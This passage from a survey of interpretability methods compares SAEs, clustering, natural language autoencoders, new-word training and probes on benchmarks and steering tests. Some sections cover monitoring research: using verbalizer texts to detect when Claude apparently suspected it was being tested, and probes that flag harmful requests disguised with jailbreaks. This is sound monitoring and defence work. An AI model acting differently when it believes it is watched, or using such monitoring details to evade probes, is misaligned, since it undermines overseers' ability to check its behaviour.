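The average similarity of a detector's five descriptions indicates how many different things it responds to. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, received some descriptions about quantities and others about indefinite articles. Each of these two subjects could have its own labelled dataset, since a single dataset would mix them.

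To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and measured how well the detector separated them from 1,000 random texts. The table gives the average AUROC. The single description comes from one of two older methods, depending on the model.

| Detectors | Single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
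| Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Latents for GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Latents for Gemma (Gemma Scope) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column takes the best of five descriptions, so it has the same selection problem as taking the best of many latents. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the AUROC of a useless description has a standard deviation of 0.092, and the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is well above that, so many of its neurons seem to have at least one good description among the five. The latents show no sign of an advantage, although the comparison may be unfair to them because the published formula gives no credit for ties.

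PRISM always writes five descriptions, whether the detector has one meaning or ten. Kopf and colleagues also found that its descriptions fitted the strongest quarter of activations better than weaker ones, which is another reason to sample across the whole range.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

A language model can also write about a hidden state directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state h in place of a word and writes a text of about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of h. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but with text in place of the latents.

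Both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that allow a good reconstruction, which raised the explained variance from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

The texts can suggest candidates that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and found some.

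However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer makes false claims about the input at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. These patterns apply only to claims about the input, since the researchers have no direct way to check claims about what the model believes.

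The texts can still be turned into labels. To detect whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read the verbalizer's text for each token. They marked the response "yes" if any of the 50 texts mentioned a test. This rule could wrongly flag many responses, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per text would flag 39% of responses if the errors were independent. But the method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 on which Claude never mentioned a test.

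Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. The texts were enough to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states better. One possible reason is that the verbalizer just rewrites the nearby text, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion.

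*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives more direct evidence of this gap, using verbalizers for Qwen3-8B. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the texts became less informative about when a book was written and about the technique behind a maths answer. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a final 50 rounds made the texts more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague. For now, the method seems better at proposing a candidate than at labelling a dataset, and a theme that recurs in many of its texts still needs labels from another source.

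### Training a new word

Researchers can also use a labelled dataset to teach the model a new word for the concept. In this method, called neologism learning, they add a token to the vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests the method in depth. Each training example contains a question followed by "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the tilde, plus one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

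They trained words for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, using 2,100 examples for each. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each word closed. A value over 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

| Concept | New word | The model's description of it | Its best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
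| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The second and third columns of figures show the results of testing the model's own definitions of the new words. Hewitt and colleagues prompted it for synonyms and longer descriptions, then used these in place of the new word. Its description of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". For the word for single-sentence answers, it produced "lack" as a synonym, which makes little sense to a human reader. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers.

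The synonyms need some caution because each new word started with the embedding of an existing word. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for using "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. These lists seem to reflect the starting word at least as much as the concept. The longer descriptions worked better, but Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote them from the model's answers to a questionnaire, so Gemini may have inferred the behaviour from the style of those answers.

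If a concept already has a name, a new word may not be needed. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a new word for short answers in Mistral 7B. It closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary instruction. For answers aimed at children, the new word closed 69% and the instruction 86%. The model gave sensible synonyms for the word for child-directed answers, such as "childlike" and "simple", but also produced made-up words such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily".

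One experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes closer to an unnamed feature, because they defined the concept only by a score. They labelled an answer "yes" if Gemini gave it a sufficiently higher average probability than it gave a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. But 63% of the new word's answers were also short, and a word trained for short answers produced high-probability answers 72% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers that were both numerical and high-probability, only 4% were short, but only 24% had a high probability. The new word may therefore mostly mean "short". A dataset with long high-probability answers and short low-probability ones would help to rule this out.

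## Comparing the methods on the same task

The results so far come from different models, texts and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell which method gives the best detectors. AxBench is the closest thing to a common test. Wu and colleagues used it to compare twelve ways of detecting a concept, and Rumbelow later ran Exemplar Partitioning, her clustering method, on the same texts.

### 500 concepts in AxBench

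AxBench has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". For each one, researchers get 72 texts that contain the concept and 72 that don't, which they can use to build or choose a detector. They then test the detector on 36 new texts of each kind. Some of the test texts without the concept are deliberately harder, because they use a related word with a different meaning. For a concept about roots in mathematics, such a text might mention the roots of a tree.

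The table gives the average AUROC at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, after Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives so that only about 1% of the texts were positive. They didn't report this F1 for the best-chosen latent, and Rumbelow reports only the AUROC.

| Method | What it uses the labels for | AUROC | F1 with about 1% positives |
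|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Building the detector | 0.965 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe | Building the detector | 0.946 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | Building the detector | 0.946 | 0.79 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Choosing a region | 0.937 | – |
| Word counts ("bag of words") | Building the detector | 0.931 | 0.56 |
| Prompting a language model | Nothing | 0.921 | 0.49 |
| SAE, best-chosen latent | Choosing a latent | 0.911 | – |
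| SAE, latent paired in advance | Nothing | 0.755 | 0.32 |

ReFT-r1, a method from the AxBench paper, learns a single direction used both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. The word-count classifier is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs, so it doesn't use the model's hidden states. The prompting method has a language model rate the concept's presence in the text from 0 to 2.

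Each concept has 36 × 36 = 1,296 positive-negative pairs in the test set. On average, the probe puts about 70 of them in the wrong order, Exemplar Partitioning 82, word counts 89, the best-chosen latent 115 and the paired latent 318. The differences among the top methods are therefore small. ReFT-r1's lead also depends on the layer. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, it scored 0.938, the probe 0.940 and the difference of means 0.942, and these differences were not statistically significant.

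The clustering method's author reported its score and took the other methods' scores from AxBench's published leaderboard. The clustering score is the best of ten configurations, which ranged from 0.832 to 0.937. Each figure is an average over 500 concepts, so luck probably added little to the best one. The more important choice was to use the average of a region's members instead of its exemplar. With averages, four of the five dictionaries scored above the best-chosen SAE latent, and one with only 226 regions reached 0.889. The SAE may have had a slight disadvantage because its developers trained it on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, not the chat version.

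### Borrowed concepts and word counts

The paired latent did much worse than the best-chosen one, although both come from the same autoencoder. Each concept began as an automatic description of its paired latent. If that description is wrong, the test measures the latent on something it doesn't respond to. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the low score to the descriptions, which often name individual tokens and miss more abstract properties.

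The source of the concepts also limits what AxBench can test. If clustering found a property that no latent represents, the discovery would not improve clustering's score.

The way the texts were produced may have helped every method that used labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives in the first set and Gemma, the model under study, wrote all the negatives, so a detector could partly learn to distinguish the two models' writing. A detector could also use the type of text. For a concept about programming, all the positives answer coding questions, but only about 15% of the negatives do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counts benefit from statistical patterns in model-written text. But prompting reached 0.921 without any training texts, so most of the concepts must be fairly easy to detect without these clues.

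Word counts nearly match the probe on AUROC but do much worse when positives are rare. If precision and recall were equal, about 44% of the texts that word counts flag would be false alarms, compared with 21% for the difference of means. Prompting does even worse, perhaps because its scale from 0 to 2 leaves little room for a strict threshold. The last column is the better guide for searching ordinary text, where most concepts are rare.

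### 113 classification tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks that did not come from SAE latents. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether a sentence is grammatical.

For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing classifiers, which included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, used the hidden state directly. In the main tests, all of them used the last token's state at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

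The researchers simulated someone who picks the classifier with the best validation score for each task and tests only that one, to avoid choosing among many classifiers by their test scores. They ran the simulation with and without SAE classifiers among the options. If SAEs offer something that ordinary probes lack, adding SAE classifiers should raise the average test score.

With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training texts, or by varying the share of positives from 5 to 95%. The procedure picked SAE classifiers for up to 40 tasks, but the average score still didn't improve. To test noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels. A noisy validation set isn't a reliable way to pick the best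 method, so they compared logistic regression with a single SAE classifier instead. The SAE classifier had no overall advantage.

Ordinary logistic regression generalised better in tests of eight tasks on shifted data, such as translated texts. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones, and it never activated on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

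An earlier Anthropic report found that SAE classifiers had a slight advantage on biology-related misuse. Those classifiers used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on 60 of their tasks. SAE classifiers beat last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks, up from 2.2%. But when the probes could also use all the tokens, through attention, the figure fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a method that used every token with one that used only the last.

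### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. Some prompts in the training data combined a harmful request with a jailbreak, which is text added to get around a model's refusals. Others contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to count its words. The final test used different collections of prompts, new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

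A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a classifier with only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. One problem is that the autoencoder loses information. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original states, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might not help.

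A score of 0.999 is surprising given how much worse Tsatsos's probes did on a collection whose harmless prompts sound harmful. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 prompts, about nine times as many as Tsatsos, and these already included several kinds of disguise. The result is good evidence that a linear probe can handle new disguises after training on similar ones, but it doesn't show that every probe for harmful requests will be this reliable.

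SAEs did help to prepare the experiment. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team still decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and keep SAEs as one tool among several.

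### Replies and later results

Some studies have found that SAE classifiers do better than ordinary ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in which tokens they use, how they select latents and what they compare them with. For example, Gallifant and others reported an advantage in 2025, but their baseline classifier used only the last token's state. As the survey points out, this doesn't explain every difference between the studies, but an SAE result is hard to interpret without a baseline that uses the same tokens.

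Newer autoencoders have narrowed the gap only a little. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the available alternatives on another benchmark, SAEBench, but was only marginally better than other SAEs on the 113 tasks. Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random dictionaries came within 3 to 8% of trained ones when a classifier could combine five latents, so such scores may depend only weakly on dictionary quality.

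Mislabelled texts can't fully explain the gap either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial hidden states with known features, so the labels are always correct. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, and logistic regression reached 0.974. But the logistic regression was trained on two million labelled states, and the test covered only the 4,096 most common features. The result shows how good a detector can become with almost unlimited labels, rather than with 144 texts.

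### The case for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they are weak evidence about the best use of SAEs. In AxBench and the 113 tasks, the researcher starts with a concept, and there are many ways to build a detector for it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do better when the researcher is trying to find the concept, because the list of latents can be searched for those that predict something of interest.

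They also explain why an unreliable latent is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a latent responds to only half of the headlines about protests. It is a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to guess that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researcher could then label all the headlines for protests without using the latent, and test the guess on those labels.

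This is a good reason not to judge a discovery tool by its detection scores alone. But discovery depends on descriptions, and the low score of the paired latents suggests that many descriptions are poor. In the study of 113 tasks, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who relied on that description would have tested the wrong hypothesis and missed the right one. Testing hypotheses afterwards removes false ones, but it can't recover a concept that was misdescribed or has no latent.

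The argument also applies to clustering, which produces candidates without labels, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts favours unsupervised methods in general. On AxBench, the best region was a better detector on average than the best SAE latent, though this doesn't show that regions are better for discovery. Showing that SAEs are especially good at discovery would require comparing them with other ways of finding unknown concepts.

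### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

The main example in Peng and colleagues' position paper is a 2025 study by Movva and others, which all five of the paper's authors co-wrote. Movva's group looked for concepts in a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people engage with a headline or a congressional speaker's party.

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
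3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and turn the description into a hypothesis, such as "headlines about X receive more engagement".

The baselines included topic models, counts of short word sequences, and prompting a language model for hypotheses. Another baseline skipped the autoencoder and selected numbers directly from the embedding. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison with the version that skipped the autoencoder is the most informative, because it suggests that the sparse latents contributed something beyond the embedding.

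Some of the thousands of latents will predict clicks by chance, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* recommends combining a search over many concepts with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. Passing these tests shows only that a concept and the outcome are correlated. For example, headlines about protests might get more clicks because they appear on days with more news.

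### SAE embeddings for data analysis

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE to study collections of text instead of the model it was trained on. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of the SAE's 65,536 latents reached. This gives one number per latent for every text, and most of the latents have a short description.

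To find what is unusual about a model's answers, researchers looked for latents that were active in more of its answers than in other models' answers. A language model turned the biggest differences into hypotheses, and another checked every answer for the proposed property. For example, Grok-4's rate of clarifying ambiguous questions was 20 percentage points higher than that of any of nine other models.

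The baselines had a language model compare the answers directly and then summarise or cluster the differences. On average, the properties that the SAE found differed more in frequency between models than those the baselines found. Comparing three models with the others took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25 to 28 million with the baselines, mainly because the SAE embeddings can be reused. Comparing just two models took 0.7 million with the SAE and 1.3 to 1.7 million with the baselines. These counts can't include training the autoencoder, which the researchers got from the company Goodfire. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project by Nick, Lily and colleagues, reported 3.3 million tokens for the two-model baseline, so the SAE's advantage there has shrunk from about five times to about two.

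A second task was to find pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly. In the training data of the language model Tulu-3, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with a latent for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to maths prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this pattern. The researchers then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even when answering coding questions with several parts and a named character. This is the strongest example in the paper because an unexpected pattern in the data led to a correct prediction about a model's behaviour.

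The search still needs a lot of human judgement. It covers about two billion possible pairs of latents, and Nick and colleagues report that many of the top candidates came from poor descriptions or from a single word that activated both latents. One latent was described as being about black holes but responded only to the word "black".

The results for clustering were mixed. Using only SAE latents related to step-by-step reasoning, the researchers grouped 1,000 solutions to maths problems by how they were written, for instance with words like "first" and "then". Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. But when a language model sorted the solutions using only the cluster descriptions, it placed 55 to 75% of each SAE cluster correctly, compared with 42 to 98% for ordinary embeddings. In the earlier account, neither SAE clusters nor those from ordinary embeddings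 matched known labels for sentiment and emotion.

The last task was to search for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", semantic search returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. Across six collections, the SAE generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining it with semantic search worked better than either alone. The argument about unknown concepts doesn't fully explain this result, because the user names the property in advance. The result suggests that SAEs can also be useful for known concepts when there are no labelled examples to train a probe on.

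### Discovery with an ordinary probe

Ordinary probes can also lead to unexpected findings. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for full stops and other punctuation did this with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. When they applied an ordinary logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also gave its highest scores to punctuation, so it would have revealed the same problem.

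In the task on grammatical sentences, too, a latent that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. A logistic regression probe also picked out many of these sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. But both had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the sentences with correct labels.

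These examples show that a probe can expose a hidden pattern in its own training data, but not that it can replace a dictionary for open-ended discovery. As Kantamneni and colleagues note, a single probe gives one direction, which may mix several patterns, while an SAE can separate them and often comes with ready-made descriptions. The case for semantic search is weaker, because in Jiang and colleagues' experiments it was a useful complement to the SAE but mostly found texts on the same subject.

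### Where error mining fits

None of these comparisons includes error mining, and there doesn't seem to be a common benchmark that covers all four methods. Error mining would be hard to add to AxBench, because its labels record whether a text contains a concept, not whether a model made a mistake. The benchmark used to test Domino and MCSD records mistakes but compares only methods for finding slices.

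A fair comparison could start from networks that researchers have trained to fail on a known group of inputs, as in the tests of Domino. Each method would get the same hidden states and list of mistakes, but not the name of the group. Researchers could rank the regions from clustering and the latents from SAEs by how common mistakes are among the inputs each one flags, and train a probe to predict the mistakes. The score could again be precision at 10, measured on new inputs. This would test discovery directly, though only for features that cause mistakes.

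## Evidence from interventions: does the model use the feature?

A detector can accurately identify a property from a hidden state even if the model never uses that property. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the input, and much of it may have no effect on later layers. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

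Suppose the later layers use only the first of each text's two numbers, and the model writes a formal reply when that number is above 1. The second number still detects negation perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but adding 1.5 to it in text n1 changes the state to (0.1, 1.5) and the reply stays informal. The confounded probe from the section on labels has a direction of about (0.89, 0.45) and an AUROC for negation of only 0.75 over all eight texts. Adding 1.5 times this direction to n1 gives about (1.4, 0.7), so the reply becomes formal. The worse detector has the larger effect because its direction is mostly "legal".

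If a later layer computes the weighted sum u·h, adding c times a direction v to h changes that sum by c(u·v). The effect therefore depends on how closely v aligns with u, which may have little to do with how well v separates the labels.

### Three interventions and a control

There are three common ways to change a state h. Here, v is a direction of length 1 and μ is the centre of a region.

| Intervention | New state | Example from the eight texts |
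|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | h + cv | Adding 1.0 × (0, 1) to a1 gives (2.0, 1.1), the state of c1 |
| Move towards a centre | (1 − α)h + αμ | Moving a1 all the way to the centre of b1 and b2 gives (0.05, 1.1) |
| Remove a direction | h − (h·v)v | Removing (0, 1) from c1 gives (2.0, 0), close to a1 |

The second intervention adds a negation to a1 but also removes "legal", because a region's centre reflects all the properties of its members. A smaller α preserves more of the original state. The third intervention can miss information that the model stores in more than one place, so if the output doesn't change after a removal, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

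A large enough change in any direction will affect the output, so researchers need a control that moves the model's internal state as far as the real intervention does, such as adding a random vector of the same length as the intervention's change. Removing a random direction from the state is too weak a control, because that direction is nearly at right angles to the state and removing it changes almost nothing.

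### A Java import and a full stop

The September 2026 experiment that sorted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 2,048 clusters also included an intervention. It replaced the layer-20 state of the prompt's last token with one that pointed towards a cluster's centre and was as far from the average state as the original. Later tokens could then attend to the replacement.

One prompt ended with "import java". Without the intervention, the model continued with Java's own packages, starting with ".io.InputStream". When the author intervened with the centre of a cluster that mostly contained the token "org" in Java imports, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier" and then imported "org.junit.Test", as if the prompt had ended with "org". The other prompt broke off mid-sentence, after "was". With the centre of a cluster for sentence-final full stops, the model continued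 with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

These two examples are the only published evidence, and they come with no success rate or control. They show that a cluster's centre can substitute for a real hidden state. But each cluster corresponds closely to one token, so a state recorded at a real "org" would presumably have had the same effect. To test whether the clusters matter, one could repeat the replacement for many clusters and prompts, and compare the results with those from using the average of a random group of states, placed at the same distance.

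### Regions and latents

Shafran and colleagues tested their mixture of factor analyzers, which describes each region by a centre and a few local directions, on two kinds of intervention. The first was localization, or finding the part of a hidden state that controls a particular piece of information. For example, one can copy part of the state for "Tokyo" into the state for "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan. Another localization task looked for the part that controls the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions.

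Both the mixture and the sparse autoencoder learned their dictionaries without labels, but a mask trained on labelled examples chose which components to copy. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the three kinds of geographical fact (continent, country and language) averaged. DAS is a supervised method that learns new directions for each task.

| Model and task | Principal components | SAE | Mixture | Mask without a dictionary | DAS |
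|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, geography | 59.7 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geography | 61.7 | 61.7 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on every task and came close to DAS on geography. For answer position, it scored far below DAS and, in Llama, also below principal components. When Shafran and colleagues allowed only the regions' centres in Gemma, the geography scores hardly changed, but the answer-position score fell from 80% to 39%. The model therefore seems to represent a city's country mostly by which region the state is in, and an answer's position mostly by where the state lies within its region.

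The second test was steering. The researchers moved the state towards a region's centre, or added a latent's direction, and had the model continue the words "I think that". They tried 15 strengths for each of 250 regions or latents. GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the description of the region or latent, and only the best-scoring strength counted. In Gemma, the median score for regions was roughly twice that for latents. In Llama, the median for regions was about a third higher, except at layer 8, where regions scored lower.

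Part of this gap may come from poor descriptions of the latents, as in AxBench, since the descriptions of regions and latents came from different procedures. The supervised method ReFT-r1 and ordinary prompting both did better than the regions. Steering with a region's centre is therefore promising when there are no labels, but it is not the best way to produce a given concept.

### MAxBench and concepts with many values

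Most steering tests use concepts that are either present or absent. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that ended with that word. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the word in four language models.

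Five of the methods describe a concept as a subspace with an offset. The points in such a subspace have the form

p = Lq + b,

where b is the average state for the concept, L contains up to 16 directions, and q gives the position along them. The methods differ in how they choose L. To test a subspace, the researchers draw q at random, move the model's state towards p, and have the model answer an ordinary prompt. They repeat this for 30 random points on each of five prompts.

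A good representation of "animals" should produce only animals, which the benchmark calls exclusivity, and all kinds of animals, which it calls completeness. For exclusivity, a language model rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expresses the concept. For completeness, the language model lists the animals in all the answers and sorts them into categories such as birds and fish. The completeness score is the entropy of the animals plus the entropy of the categories, each scaled to between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the answers mention only dogs, and rises as the answers spread more evenly over different animals and categories.

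The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two scores and the scores for fluency and following the prompt. The table gives averages over the concepts, with each method at its best number of directions.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Subspace from differences between values, with offset | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
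| Principal components, with offset | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Random points around the average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The subspaces with an offset did better than the single directions in all four models, and Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of this to the offset. In the example of the eight texts, the offset matters because it contains what the legal texts have in common, while the directions describe only how they differ. The legal texts have an average of (1.925, 0.525) and differ mainly in the second number. A subspace through this average along (0, 1) contains points such as (1.925, 0) and (1.925, 1), which are all legal. Without the offset,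 it would contain points such as (0, 0) and (0, 1), none of which are legal.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to single directions. The benchmark draws the position along a direction from a normal distribution around zero, so about half of the points lie on the side away from the concept. It is more common to add a fixed positive amount of the direction, but the researchers report that this made the model repeat a few animals or countries, which would lower its completeness. ReFT-r1 had the highest detection score at layer 20 in AxBench but the lowest score on this benchmark in three of the four models. The concepts and models differed, but this is a good reason not to infer one kind of success from the other.

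The last row tests whether the subspaces' directions matter by steering with points scattered in every direction around the concept's average. In the smallest model, these points worked nearly as well as the subspaces. In the other three they worked much worse, and in Qwen the fluency score fell to 0.27 out of 2. The random movement may have ruined the text, so steering with the average alone would be a useful test. In the smallest model, the scattered points also produced answers as varied as those from the subspaces. A variety of animals in the output is therefore weak evidence that a subspace represents all of them, since the model can produce that variety once it is writing about animals.

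For days of the week, the researchers also fitted a closed curve through the average states of the seven days. In the largest model, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting and at most 1.84 for the subspaces. In Llama, it scored 1.71, below prompting and all five subspaces. The curve needs values with a known order, so it can't replace a subspace for animals, which have no such order.

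Prompting worked best in three of the four models. It did badly only in the smallest, which often failed to include the concept when asked. A request is usually enough to get a text about animals, but prompting can't locate the concept in the hidden states, so it doesn't replace an intervention as a test of a candidate feature.

### Editing with partly random dictionaries

A successful intervention can make a dictionary look better than it is. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same kind of city test on trained autoencoders and on versions with random parts. The score averages two measures: whether the targeted fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and whether the other facts stay the same (people in Paris still speak French). At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72, and the version whose directions stay close to their random start scored 0.73. When every direction had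 to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random start, the score was still 0.68.

The versions with a completely random part did worse, at 0.55 to 0.56 with random directions and 0.40 to 0.64 with a random encoder, so training does help. But the test also uses labels to train a mask over 73,728 latents, and many latents that mean little individually can still add up to the difference between Paris and Tokyo. A good editing score therefore shows that some combination of latents controls the fact, but not that any single latent represents it. The same caution applies to the localization results for the mixture, which also depend on a trained mask.

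### A latent that doesn't match its label

A latent's description can also be misleading. Researchers usually write it from the texts that activate the latent most, then check it by steering at a single strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) instead tried a range of strengths, several latents at once, and random directions of equal size.

One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the latent's effect, strengthening it should not make such phrases less common. On questions about the model itself, 87.5% of the normal answers contained a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, this fell to 34.4%, and the model wrote in a contemplative voice about introspection and the nature of thought. At +1000, none of the answers contained a disclaimer.

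However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had no repeated phrases and a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text had flagged none of the answers at +500. A latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the model started to write as "we" in every answer. About 89% of these answers were still intact. This result is easier to reconcile with the latent's label, because a model that stops writing disclaimers has to write something else, and the latent needn't represent that replacement.

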